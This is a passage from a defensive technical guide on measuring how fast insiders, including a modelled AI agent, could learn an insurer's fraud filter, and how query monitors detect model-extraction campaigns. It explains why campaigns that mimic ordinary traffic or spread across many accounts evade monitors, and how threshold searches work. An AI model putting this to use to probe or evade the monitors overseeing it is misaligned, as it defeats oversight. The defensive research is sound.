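Even if every run fails, a defender can calculate an upper bound on the success rate. Let q be the chance that a single run reaches the target. The chance that 20 independent runs all fail is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139. The 95% upper bound after 20 failures is therefore about 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failed runs with no successes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

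The bound accounts for random variation in which claims arrive and where the surrogate's training starts. All 20 runs used the same script, so the bound doesn't account for an insider with a better method. A thousand failures by a poor script would give a bound of 0.3% but would show little about what a capable insider could do. Evaluators should always list the strategies tested beside the bound.

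### A probability within a number of queries

Privacy auditors state such results as a number of attempts and a probability of success. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call a passage of training text (n, p)-extractable if a language model, given the start of the passage, produces the rest at least once in n attempts with probability at least p. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then n must be at least log(1 − p)/log(1 − q). For one passage in their paper, q was 16.2%, so 14 attempts are enough for a 90% chance.

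Their formula doesn't work for someone learning a detector because it assumes independent attempts with the same chance of success each time. An insider learns from every verdict, and no single query can reach the target alone. The team can still report that an insider reaches the target within n queries with probability p, if p is the share of runs that did so. For example, the team could report that "an engineer reaches the target within 560 queries with probability 0.5". Each point on the distribution of queries to target gives another such statement.

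Hayes and colleagues do not set acceptable values for n and p, because these depend on the stakes. They suggest making sure that n exceeds the number of queries the adversary can make. For an insider, a sensible n is the number of responses the access profile allows before the organisation replaces the detector. If the insurer retrains its filter once a year, n for a clerk is 10,000.

The full statement also needs the accuracy target. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a version with a third number, ε, for how far the recovered text may differ from the original. After 20 failed runs, the insurer's full statement would be that a clerk has at most a 14% chance of learning, within 10,000 queries, to predict 90% of holds with few false positives.

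The formula does apply to several insiders who work separately, because their attempts are independent. If each of thirty clerks had a 14% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99%. Twenty failed runs are therefore weak reassurance for an office of thirty.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu and colleagues define a stronger standard, under which any adversary who sees only a language model's outputs needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to extract a protected passage. Test runs can't establish a guarantee that strong for a detector, because they cover only the strategies someone thought of. But the minimum of 160 verdicts for recovering the filter's weights comes from a counting argument, so it holds for every strategy.

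### Leakage in bits

Queries to target depend on which target the team picked. A measure that doesn't is the number of candidate detectors that the responses have ruled out. Ajarra and Basu define identity leakage after t responses as

leakage = log₂(candidates before / candidates still consistent after t responses).

If an insider starts with 1,000 candidates and the responses leave 20, the leakage is log₂(1,000/20), or 5.64 bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates. Leakage adds up over time, so if the first week reduces 1,000 candidates to 200 and the second reduces 200 to 20, the leakage is 2.32 bits in the first week and 3.32 in the second.

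The calculation needs a finite list of candidates that includes the real detector, and a way to count those that fit the clerk's observations. It suits a rule with a few adjustable settings, such as a limit that could be any of 1,000 amounts. The insurer's filter has 2¹⁶⁰ candidates even with 8-bit weights, far too many to list. The team could draw a million random candidates and see what share fits the observations, but after about 20 bits of leakage it would expect only one to fit. For continuous weights, the ratio of two volumes can replace the ratio of two counts, although estimating those volumes in 20 dimensions requires a specialist.

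Responses must also be consistent. If the detector sometimes gives different verdicts on identical claims, or changes version partway through, a single response can eliminate the real detector from the list of candidates. The number of remaining candidates may then fall to zero, and the formula has no value.

Even a correct figure in bits doesn't measure how well the insider can predict verdicts. The 20 remaining candidates may agree on nearly every claim or disagree about all the holds. For example, the filter that holds at most one of 100 policy types has 101 candidates. Once an insider has seen 50 types paid, 51 candidates remain and the leakage is about one bit out of a possible 6.66, yet the insider can already predict the verdict for every claim of those 50 types. Bits are most useful for comparing two responses on the same small detector, and they shouldn't replace the query curve.

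### What one type of response adds

To measure how much one type of response contributes to exposure, the team runs the same prober with and without that type, as Oksuz and colleagues recommend for explanations. The team can report the difference as extra holds predicted after a fixed number of queries, or as the reduction in queries needed to reach the target.

Keeping the prober fixed means using the same claims in the same order, the same random seeds, the same families of surrogate and the same tuning effort. The training method must still change enough to use the added response. If it ignores the scores, for example, their measured benefit will be zero even if they are useful.

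A comparison can overstate the value of explanations if the attacks also differ in other ways. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used explanations to identify a model's training data and did much better than older attacks. When its designers removed the explanations but kept the rest of the new procedure, it still beat the older attacks by a wide margin, so the explanations accounted for only part of the improvement. Oksuz and colleagues also cite a matched comparison on copying image classifiers, in which explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 points on two simple sets of images and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. Because the benefit depended on the task, a defender has to measure it on its own detector.

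When an insider sees several types of response, the team should test both adding each one to the verdict alone and removing each one from the full set. Suppose the insurer is considering showing reasons on the analyst's screen, which already shows the verdict and the score. In this invented example, the medians are as follows.

| What the analyst sees | Median queries to target |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 21,000 |
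| Verdict and reason | 7,000 |
| Verdict and score | 600 |
| Verdict, score and reason | 580 |

Adding reasons to bare verdicts reduces the number of queries the analyst needs by 14,000, but removing reasons from the full screen increases it by only 20. Scores and reasons reveal much of the same information, so reasons make a large difference only when the analyst can't see the score. A team that had only tested removing responses from the full screen would have concluded that reasons were harmless. Oksuz and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a defence blurred a model's confidence scores but left its explanations unchanged, and attacks that used the explanations still worked well.

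### Detection when the insider knows everything

A low query count means that an insider can learn the detector quickly, but the insider may still be unable to defeat it. Dreadnode calls copying the attack that unlocks all the others, but how much copying helps depends on what the insider can change. A clerk may know every weight in the refund detector but can't change the date a customer opened an account, so a recently opened account still adds 1.5 to the score.

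The report therefore needs a second figure, the detection rate against an insider who is assumed to know the detector completely. The referee can calculate it for the insurer on the frozen copy:

1. Take a set of past claims that investigators confirmed as fraudulent.
2. For each claim, list the fields that the insider could have entered differently, and the limits that other records place on each.
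3. Calculate the lowest score that any permitted combination of entries could produce.
4. Count the claims whose lowest score is still above the threshold.

The filter would hold every claim in that count, whatever the insider knew. The third step is simple for a linear filter if the limits on each field are independent. For other models, software may give only a lower bound on the score, which makes the measured detection rate lower than the true one. Because the output is a count, nobody has to build or store a claim that gets past the filter, and the exercise stays within its authorisation.

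Suppose the filter held 160 of 200 confirmed frauds and would still have held 110 of them against a clerk who knew everything about it. Detection would fall from 80% to 55%, so 25 percentage points depend on secrecy. The 80% is probably too high, because investigators mostly examine claims the filter has held and so confirm few of the frauds it missed. Frauds found through tip-offs or audits are a fairer sample, if the insurer has enough of them.

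How hard a filter is to copy and how much fraud it catches after being copied are separate measurements, and neither can replace the other. An engineer might copy one filter in 30 seconds, yet it might still catch 55% of their frauds. Another filter might resist copying for a year and then catch only 5%. The organisation using the second filter relies far more on its staff not knowing how the filter works. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for language models, showing that a limit on how well an adversary can tell whether a text was in the training data doesn't limit how easily the adversary can extract it.

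### A one-page report

In an informal survey described in INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), only 32% of respondents said they could determine whether their insider threat programme worked. INSA, a US intelligence and national-security association, advises against counting activities that don't support a decision. It also warns that senior managers who find metrics hard to understand may instead ask whether a programme is on time and within budget.

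An exposure report should fit on one page and give both the number of queries and the working time they would take. The example below is for the insurer, and all its figures are invented.

| Insider | Queries allowed | Runs that reached the target | Lowest tenth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10,000 (50 weeks) | 0 of 20 | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI agent | 40,000 (10 weeks) | 17 of 20 | 13,000 (3.3 weeks) | 22,000 (5.5 weeks) |
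| Analyst | 25,000 (50 weeks) | 20 of 20 | 250 (half a week) | 600 (1.2 weeks) |
| Engineer | 25,000 (42 minutes) | 20 of 20 | 310 (31 seconds) | 560 (56 seconds) |

| Entry | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Detector | Claims filter, version 7, which holds 1% of claims; the frozen copy matched all 10,000 production verdicts in the week checked |
| Target, set before the first query | Predict at least 90% of holds, with at most 10 false holds per 9,900 paid claims |
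| Held-out claims | 40,000, including 400 holds; flag agreement is accurate to about three points either way |
| Clerk before any queries | Predicts 22% of holds, from the handling manual |
| Clerk after 10,000 queries | Predicts 78% of holds (median); overall agreement is 99.7%, against 99.0% for a blank surrogate |
| Clerk's chance of reaching the target | At most 14% within 10,000 queries, at 95% confidence, for the strategies tried |
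| Effect of the score | Without it, the analyst's median rises from 600 to 21,000 queries |
| Detection with full knowledge | The filter held 160 of 200 confirmed frauds, and would hold 110 against a clerk who knew it completely |
| Strategies tried | Claims in order of arrival for the clerk, agent and analyst; uncertain claims and a halving search for the engineer |
| Not tested | Appeal letters, and the order of the investigators' queue |

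The clerk's row and the AI agent's row come from the same 20 runs. None had reached the target by 10,000 queries, the clerk's limit for one year, but 17 had by 40,000. If the team had stopped at 10,000, it would have recorded only failures, and a reader might have concluded that the filter was hard to copy. Thirty clerks who pooled their notes would exceed 13,000 claims in just over two weeks.

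## Whether the probing would be noticed in time

The insurer's engineer took a median of 56 seconds to reach the target, and the AI agent took a median of five and a half weeks. The danger depends on how soon someone at the insurer would step in. A target that takes 1,000 queries to reach is fairly safe if the insurer catches the insider after 200, but unsafe if it catches them only after 5,000.

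Many organisations already run a monitor, which is software that checks records of staff activity and raises an alarm about anything unusual. It is separate from the detector, which assesses the claims those staff handle. An exposure exercise can measure how fast an insider learns and how fast the monitor raises an alarm, then combine the two measurements.

### How much the insider knows at the first alarm

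The combined measure, knowledge held at first detection, is the accuracy of the insider's surrogate when the monitor first raises an alarm about them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, uses a version of it for people who copy language models. For each run, the referee notes the week of the first alarm, counts the queries up to that point and reads the surrogate's flag agreement from the query curve. The team should also report the share of runs that end without an alarm.

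An insider can learn a lot even if the alarm comes promptly. Khilar trained a small language model on the answers that a copying campaign would have collected at 1,640 queries a week. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. One monitor typically raised an alarm in the first week, when the model had gained 8.8 percentage points. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, the same monitor took three weeks, and the gain grew to 12.7 points. The full gain from 10,000 queries was 15.9 points, so the campaign had more than half of it by the first-week alarm.

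An insider also keeps learning until somebody acts on the alert. Costa and Spooner suggest measuring latency, the average time between an activity and the alert about it, but the wait between the alert and a decision also matters. If alerts sit in a queue for two weeks, an insider who makes 200 queries a week makes another 400 in that time.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a supervisor at the insurer can correct and resubmit claims, makes 200 queries a week, and needs 1,000 to reach the target. In normal work the supervisor resubmits an average of 20 claims a week, with a standard deviation of 5. Probing raises the average to 25.

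A single week with 25 resubmissions is weak evidence of probing, so the monitor combines the evidence across weeks. Each week, it divides the probability of that week's count under probing by the probability of the same count under normal work, then multiplies a running product by the result. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the insurer accepts. During normal work the product averages 1, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

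During probing, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of D a week. D is the weekly statistical difference between probing and normal work, which statisticians call relative entropy. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so

average weeks to alarm ≈ ln(1/α) / D.

Khilar takes this estimate from work that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. For counts that follow a bell curve, D is half the square of the shift in the average, measured in standard deviations. The supervisor's shift is one standard deviation, so D = 0.5. With α = 1%, the alarm takes 4.6/0.5, or about 9 weeks, on average, but the supervisor finishes in 5. For the alarm to take 5 weeks on average, D would have to be 0.92, which means nearly seven extra resubmissions a week instead of five.

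If the supervisor stops probing once they reach the target, the alarm may never sound, because the evidence declines after the work returns to normal. In this example, the product reaches 100 within the first five weeks only about one time in five. The team should therefore report the share of runs in which the alarm sounded before the target was reached, as well as the average time to an alarm.

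The formula assumes that the weeks are independent and that the monitor's designers know what probing looks like. In practice, they have to calibrate the monitor on past records, which limits how much evidence one week can supply. Khilar had 320 past samples of traffic for comparison, so one week could add at most about 2.24 to the logarithm. An alarm needed 4.6, so even an obvious campaign took three weeks to detect. The insurer's engineer would finish probing within a minute, and only a continuous check, such as a limit on how many claims the test endpoint receives in ten seconds, could raise an alarm before then.

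The clerk and the AI agent, by contrast, process claims in order of arrival and submit nothing extra, so their queries are the same as those of a colleague who learns nothing. D is therefore zero, and any alarm would be a false one, however long the monitoring lasts. The same is true of the analyst, who only reads finished claims. A monitor could still find other traces of their learning, such as a spreadsheet of past verdicts or a file where the agent saves them.

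### Monitoring queries for coordinated copying

Much of the research on monitoring queries concerns outsiders who copy a language model through many accounts. Khilar asked whether the model's provider could detect this from the text of the queries alone. Khilar used WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar designed several monitors on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then froze them and tested them once on 17 later weeks not used in the design. The simulated campaigns used 50 colluding accounts, each sending as many queries as a typical user.

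The best monitors looked for groups of accounts whose queries departed from normal traffic in the same way. On the 17 untouched weeks, three such monitors caught 86% to 100% of naive campaigns, which sent maths problems straight from a dataset. In the earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately had caught at most 1%. Khilar set the thresholds for false alarms in 1% of tests but got just under 2%, and advises providers to plan for twice the intended rate.

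The colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In one experiment, the colluders as a group still scored above the alarm threshold, but the monitor no longer identified the right accounts. Campaigns that looked more like ordinary use were also harder to catch. Some evaded every monitor, but they gained at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign. That figure comes from one small model and one maths test.

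Khilar concludes that ordinary coordinated use limits what such a monitor can detect. Students with the same homework stand out as a group, and so does a company testing a model from several accounts. A campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these groups. When groups of three or ten accounts worked through a standard maths test, one monitor raised an alarm 87% to 88% of the time, about as often as it did for copying.

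Khilar also proves a limit that applies to any monitor. Suppose the insurer runs quality checks one week in ten, and these produce exactly the same activity as probing. A monitor can't flag a week of probing more often than it flags a week of checks. If its overall false-alarm rate is 1%, it can flag at most 10% of the weeks with checks, so it can catch probing at most 10% of the time.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a simpler method in June that compares a window of 1,500 consecutive queries with past normal traffic. An encoder turns each query into an embedding, and a standard statistic measures how far the new set of embeddings lies from the old set. The provider sets the threshold by comparing normal traffic with other normal traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table gives the average results for 14 pairings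 of attack queries with normal queries.

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

When Khilar tried this method on WildChat's development weeks, it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time with a threshold meant to give 1%. This is probably because real users' topics change from week to week, whereas the normal queries in the original tests came from fixed collections. An employer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own recent records before relying on a published one.

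### Looking for one insider

An employer has some advantages over the provider of a public model. It knows who uses each account, so it doesn't have to work out which accounts belong together, the task at which Khilar's monitors failed in large populations. It can also add up one person's activity over months and compare a clerk with 29 others who do the same job.

The comparison with colleagues matters if someone has been probing for a long time, because their own past records then contain the activity the monitor is supposed to find. Liu, Guo and Dong tested this contamination by adding attack queries to the past traffic used for comparison. With 1% contamination, the detection rate for windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the method raised false alarms on 62.7% of normal windows.

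The main disadvantage is that one person makes few queries. At 200 claims a week, a clerk takes seven and a half weeks to fill a window of 1,500. A window of 100 takes half a week, but Liu, Guo and Dong found that windows this small caught only 1.2% of cases when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, and 4.8% when they made up 10%. Pooling the claims of all thirty clerks fills the larger window in less than two days, but a clerk who only probed would then account for just 3.3% of it.

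Small windows did work when attack queries made up a quarter or more of the traffic, so the insurer could monitor each person separately and hope to catch those who probe heavily. But in some of these tests, the attack queries were text derived from Wikipedia and the normal traffic was text such as film reviews, so the two differed clearly in subject. An insider's queries are all plausible insurance claims, so they probably differ much less from normal traffic.

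The insurer may have more success monitoring the activity around the queries. Clerks have little reason to open closed claims that nobody assigned to them, or to export hundreds of verdicts. The rarer an action is in normal work, the more evidence it supplies and the larger D becomes.

A decoy, which takes this idea further, is a file or system that nobody needs for their job, such as a document that claims to list the filter's weights. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of decoys that allows for innocent employees who open one by accident, and compares raising an alarm after one, two or three contacts. Waiting for a second or third contact often lowered the expected loss, but an alarm at the first contact could be better when the loss from delay was large relative to the loss from a false accusation. The model assumes rates of contact,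 which an employer would have to estimate from its own records. Decoys also would not catch a clerk who learns only from assigned claims.

### Mistaken alerts about staff

At a weekly false-alarm rate of 1%, an organisation with 2,000 employees gets 20 false alarms a week. If these fell at random, about four in ten innocent employees would receive at least one within 50 weeks. If one employee were probing and the monitor flagged them every second week, only one alert in 41 would concern that employee.

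Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied monitors that score each working day in simulated office records. An alert is not evidence of misconduct, because a day can score high when it is unusual for that worker, when the worker differs from the people in the training data, or when the record contains details that are hard to predict.

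Angdembay measured how well the scores ranked an insider's days of misuse above the same person's normal days, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores reached 0.684 when they covered the whole record, including job details and personality ratings, and 0.851 when they covered only the person's activity. Including job details and personality ratings can therefore make a monitor worse at showing when an employee did something unusual.

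Monitoring can also flag the same innocent people repeatedly. An employer might require alarms in two consecutive weeks before anyone looks at a case, which would cut mistaken alerts from 20 a week to one every five weeks if the mistakes were independent from week to week. The reduction would be smaller if some employees scored high every week because they have unusual jobs.

The employer can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, but detection then takes longer. The nine-week estimate still holds when nobody knows when the probing will start, if the employer accepts an average of one false alarm per worker every 100 weeks. This follows from a classical result that Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) restate in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. When the average number of weeks between false alarms, γ, is large, the shortest achievable average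 delay is about ln(γ)/D.

A stricter employer might want at most a 1% chance of ever flagging a given innocent worker. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that the delay must then grow with the logarithm of t, the number of normal weeks before the probing starts. The estimate becomes roughly ln(t/α)/D. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that to apply the 1% limit to all n employees together, the monitor has to multiply its alarm threshold by n, which adds ln(n)/D weeks.

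The table compares these rules for 2,000 employees, with D = 0.5 and probing that starts after 100 normal weeks.

| Limit on false alarms | Mistaken alerts | Weeks to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One per worker every 100 weeks, on average | 20 a week | 9 |
| 1% chance of ever flagging a given innocent worker | At most 20 in total, on average | 18 |
| 1% chance of ever flagging any innocent worker | Usually none | 34 |

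The supervisor needs five weeks and would usually finish probing before being noticed, whichever of these rules is used. The loosest rule offers little protection against this insider and produces 20 mistaken alerts a week.

According to Angdembay, CERT's guidance separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes a suspicion, and emphasises confidentiality. At the insurer, a reviewer could check the records for an innocent explanation, such as a new role, cover for an absent colleague, or a software fault that forced staff to resubmit claims. The reviewer should do this before the employee's manager or colleagues hear about the alert.

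### Testing the monitor without warning its operators

The exercise has to test both the monitoring software and the people who read its alerts. The software test can run offline, and the operators do not need to know about it.

1. The referee copies past activity records, replaces names with codes, and sets aside weeks that nobody used to set the monitor's thresholds.
2. A script picks an employee with the right role and a random starting week, then adds the red team's recorded queries at the pace that the access profile allows.
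3. The monitor runs on the altered records, and the script notes the week of the first alarm about that employee.
4. The monitor runs again on the same weeks without the added queries.

The last step follows Khilar, who counted an alarm as a detection only if it occurred when the campaign was present and did not occur when the campaign was removed. Otherwise a monitor that raised alarms constantly would appear to catch everyone. Repeating the test a few hundred times shows how much the time to alarm varies, and the referee can combine each alarm time with the corresponding query curve.

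Before relying on these results, the team should check that real activity reaches the monitor. A tester resubmits a few harmless claims on the live system, and someone with access to the monitor's records checks that they appear there. If the insurer doesn't log its test endpoint, for example, the offline test will have used records that the real monitor never receives.

The operators must not know they are being tested. Waiting for a live alarm could take nine weeks, so the referee can place an alert from the offline test directly in the operators' queue. The alert should name a tester's account, never a real colleague's. The account needs an ordinary work history, because an empty one would reveal the test. The referee records when an operator opens the alert and when someone decides what to do about it. Adding the delay between the alert and that decision to the time to alarm gives the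 total time the insider has to learn.

Only a small control group should know the date of the test, which the group can draw at random. Its members might be the monitoring team's senior manager, the detector's owner and a lawyer. The group has to see every escalation before it leaves the monitoring team, so that the group can end the test before anyone calls the police or questions an employee. It is fair to tell the operators at the start of the year that unannounced tests will happen, and to explain each test to them afterwards. The results should not name individual operators.

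Each test alert takes time that the operators could have spent on a real one, so the team can run only a few. If the operators dismiss all five test alerts, their true rate of catching such cases could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The team should therefore report the number of tests alongside the result.

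## Using the results to restrict access

At the invented insurer, most insiders would finish learning the filter before the monitor raised an alarm, so the insurer has to limit what they can learn. For each role, the team compares how many answers the fastest tenth of insiders need to reach the target with how many the role receives while one version of the filter is in service. If the role receives more than those insiders need, the insurer should change what the role sees or how often it sees it.

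The table uses the exercise's invented results and assumes that each version stays in service for 50 weeks.

| Insider | Answers the fastest tenth need | Answers received in 50 weeks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | More than 10,000 | 10,000 | Keep the verdict, but close other clerks' files |
| AI agent | 13,000 | 200,000 | Remove the verdict |
| Analyst | 250 | 25,000 | Remove the score |
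| Engineer | 310 | No limit | Replace open access with a fixed set of test claims |

The clerk's row makes the risk look smaller than it is, because clerks can pool their notes. Blocking clerks from opening each other's files won't stop them from talking, but it will stop one clerk from quietly reading everyone's results. The AI agent doesn't need to see the verdict, because it finishes its work before the filter scores the claim. If the agent makes a mistake, a person can send the claim back with the error marked.

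Before changing the live system, the team should rerun the measurement loop with the proposed response. It has already done this for the analyst. Without the score, the median number of answers needed rises from 600 to 21,000, or 42 weeks of work. More than half of determined analysts would therefore still succeed within the 50 weeks, so the insurer needs to do more than remove the score. Halving the number of claims on the analyst's screen would raise the median to 84 weeks.

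The decision also depends on what each insider could do with the knowledge. The analyst can't enter or edit claims, so knowing every weight is of little use to them without help from someone who can. The team can measure this by calculating a separate detection rate for each role, assuming the insider knows the detector fully but can change only the fields that role can edit.

### What the measures achieve and what they cost

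| Measure | Effect on an insider | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in place of a score | Large for the analyst | Reviewers can't rank cases by urgency |
| Coarser score | Uncertain, and badly placed bands can help the insider | Less precise ranking |
| Delayed answers | Small without a query limit | Mistakes last longer, and staff can't answer customers |
| Pooled answers | Large if the insider has no other way to see verdicts | Staff can't correct individual mistakes |
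| Fewer reasons | Depends on what else the insider sees | Slower reviews and harder appeals |
| Query limit | Large if the job needs few answers | Work stops when the limit runs out |
| Metered test endpoint | Large for an engineer | Slower testing, and more faults reach production |
| Separation of duties | Doesn't slow learning, but limits its use | More staff and more handovers |

The effect of a coarser score is hard to predict. If the screen showed one decimal place instead of two, the counting argument's minimum for the filter's 20 weights would rise only from 25 answers to 47. But the practical effect could be much larger, because the rounding errors would be ten times as big and averaging them out could take about 100 times as many claims.

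Showing score bands can reveal more about the detector than showing only "paid" or "held". Suppose the analyst's screen shows green for the lower half of scores, amber for the rest of the paid claims and red for holds. An ordinary claim then gives the analyst about one bit of information, compared with 0.08 bits from the verdict alone. The line between green and amber uses the same weights as the line between paid and held, so the analyst can learn the weights from common claims and then look for the threshold for holds. If reviewers need bands to decide which held claims to open first, the insurer should band only the holds. Splitting the holds into three equal groups raises the information in an ordinary claim from 0.08 bits to only 0.10.

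Delay alone does little. With a four-week delay, the clerk waits an extra four weeks for the first answer, and later answers arrive at the usual rate. The engineer can reduce the number of waits by submitting claims in batches, although delay seems more of an obstacle when each claim depends on the previous verdict. At one claim a day, narrowing a threshold to a thousandth of its range takes ten days. Nine evenly spaced claims a day cut the range to a tenth each time, so the search takes three days, and submitting 999 claims at once reduces it to one. The insurer therefore has to combine the delay with a limit.

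Pooled answers hide which claims the filter held. A clerk who learns only how many of the week's 200 claims it held gets at most about 2.5 bits of information a week instead of 16. However, customers phone to ask about their claims, and someone has to be able to tell them whether a claim was held.

Removing reasons blocks only one source of explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks on services that return no explanations, in which the attacker works them out from the model's predictions or from a surrogate model. Blurring explanations isn't dependable either. In one study they review, adding simple noise changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Query limits also don't protect what a general summary of the model, such as the insurer's training guide, has already revealed.

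The most useful restriction for the engineer is a fixed set of perhaps 100 test claims chosen by somebody else. The engineer can run the set after every software change, but learns nothing new from repeated runs while the filter stays the same. Other tests can use a practice filter with invented weights. If a fault appears only when the real filter processes an unusual claim, the engineer can ask the filter's owner to run that claim.

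Separation of duties makes it harder for insiders to use what they learn about the detector, though it does not slow their learning. The CERT insider-threat centre's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) recommends it together with least privilege, which means giving people only the access their job requires. At the insurer, nobody who sees scores should enter, edit or approve claims. If underwriters record the date a policy began, a clerk who knows how much that date affects the score still can't change it. Two people who collude can get round the separation, and a small office may not have enough staff for it.

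### A worked query limit

A team without its own query curve can use a published one as a rough substitute. In Gaikwad's income task, a surrogate trained on chosen inputs disagreed with the detector on 5.3% of held-out inputs after 200 answers and on 0.6% after 1,000. A team that wants to keep disagreement above 5% would therefore need to limit a deliberate prober to about 200 answers per model version. The curve is an average over 20 runs, so a cautious team would set the limit lower.

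A fraud analyst who picks 40 cases a day from a long queue reaches 200 answers by the end of the first week. Five analysts who share notes reach 200 in a day and 1,000 by the end of the week. To keep the five together within a limit of 200, the organisation could allow each of them only 40 answers, which is one day's work. If the model stays in service for a year, the same limit would allow even a lone analyst less than one answer per working day.

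The result is similar for an analyst who takes cases in order of arrival. Interpolating the curve for random inputs gives a limit of about 420 answers, which is just over two weeks of cases. If each verdict came with a counterfactual, the limit would fall to about 85, or two days. Any limit low enough to protect the model would stop the analyst from doing the job, so the organisation has to change the detector's responses instead.

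The 5% figure suits the income task, where both groups are common. It would be useless for the insurer because even a blank surrogate does better than 5% there, so the insurer should read its limit from its own flag-agreement curve.

Query limits work for roles that need few answers. An engineer who sends 50 test claims per release starts well below the 310 that the fastest tenth needed, but would reach that number during the seventh release on the same version of the filter. The limit therefore has to cover the whole life of a version. With a daily limit of ten claims, an insider could still send 310 in 31 days.

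Limits also have to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone can spread their queries across several accounts. Gaikwad cites a case from February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three competing laboratories that were copying its capabilities. They had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each. An employer should also count each AI agent's queries toward the limit of the person or team that runs it, since someone can start ten copies of an agent in a minute.

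### Sending borderline cases to review

Whether referring cases to a reviewer protects the detector depends on which cases the detector refers. Gaikwad illustrates this with a fraud filter that scores each transaction on a single risk feature between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a threshold. The filter is allowed to refer 30% of transactions. Random referral gives every transaction a 30% chance of going to a reviewer. If the threshold is 0.6 and ordinary transactions are spread evenly across the range, near-threshold referral sends every transaction between 0.45 and 0.75 to a reviewer.

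If someone who knows the threshold tries to get a transaction of 0.59 accepted, near-threshold referral always stops the attempt, but random referral lets it through 70% of the time. Random referral works better against someone still looking for the threshold, because a referral at 0.5 reveals nothing about where the threshold is. Under the near-threshold rule, the same referral shows that the threshold lies between 0.35 and 0.65.

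With only one feature, the halving search works under either rule for someone who can choose the inputs. Near-threshold referral reveals more when verdicts are usually predictable, as they are at the insurer. If the insurer referred the 3% of claims nearest the threshold and still held 0.5% outright, an ordinary claim would give a clerk up to 0.24 bits of information, three times as much as now. Referring a random 3% instead would give about 0.08 bits.

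Gaikwad also simulated an attacker who knows the boundary exactly, using the income task and the task of recognising questions that ask for a number. In each of 200 trials, the attacker submitted up to 50 inputs that lay within a set distance of the boundary and that the detector would normally accept. A trial succeeded if the detector accepted at least one. The results were the same for both tasks.

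| Referral rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No referral | 1.000 |
| Random referral of 30% | 1.000 |
| Referral near the boundary | 0.000 |

These numbers follow almost entirely from the design. Under random referral, the attacker fails only if the detector refers all 50 inputs, which has a probability of 0.3⁵⁰. Near-boundary referral covered exactly the zone from which the attacker drew inputs, so no trial could succeed. Gaikwad set the edge of that zone at a distance that took in 90% of the test pool, so the near-boundary rule would have sent about nine in ten ordinary cases to review, three times as many as the random rule. If the near-boundary rule had referred only 30% of cases, most of the zone would have been open to the attacker.

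Mixing the two rules gives only partial protection against either kind of insider. By Gaikwad's formulas, if the filter picks a rule by coin toss for each case, someone who knows the boundary needs an average of 2.9 attempts to get an acceptance near it, compared with 1.4 under purely random referral. Someone still learning a detector with 20 features to within 1% needs roughly 380 queries, which is more than the 133 under near-threshold referral but far fewer than the thousands that random referral can require in the worst case.

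An employer can also hide referrals from the people who might learn from them. The insurer could send near-threshold claims to review and show clerks the same status, "not yet paid", for referred and held claims. Payment dates would have to match too. The clerk would then see only two outcomes, paid and not yet paid, and could learn only the boundary between them. A fraudster cares more about that boundary than about the filter's own threshold, so the team should measure exposure against the payment boundary.

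Random referral is also more useful against a knowledgeable insider than it appears in the simulation. The simulated attacker needed only one acceptance, but real fraud is often a series of thefts, such as the 18 or more counted in CERT's long-running cases. If the insurer reviewed a random 5% of claims, the chance that 18 fraudulent claims all escaped review would be 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The insurer would have to do 500 reviews a week, five times the current number of holds, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the fraud.

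### Whether to keep the detector secret

All these restrictions assume that it is worth hiding how the detector decides. Cryptographers have long warned against relying on such secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system apart from the key. By this principle, the insurer should judge its filter by the 55% of confirmed frauds it would still catch from a clerk who knew exactly how it worked. It should try to raise that figure, for example by checking claims against records that staff can't alter, and assume it could lose the other 25 percentage points at any time.

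However, a detector has nothing quite like a key. The owner of a cipher can easily replace its key with another random one, but a filter with random weights would catch hardly any fraud. The closest equivalent is random referral, because staff can know the rule and still not know which claims it will pick.

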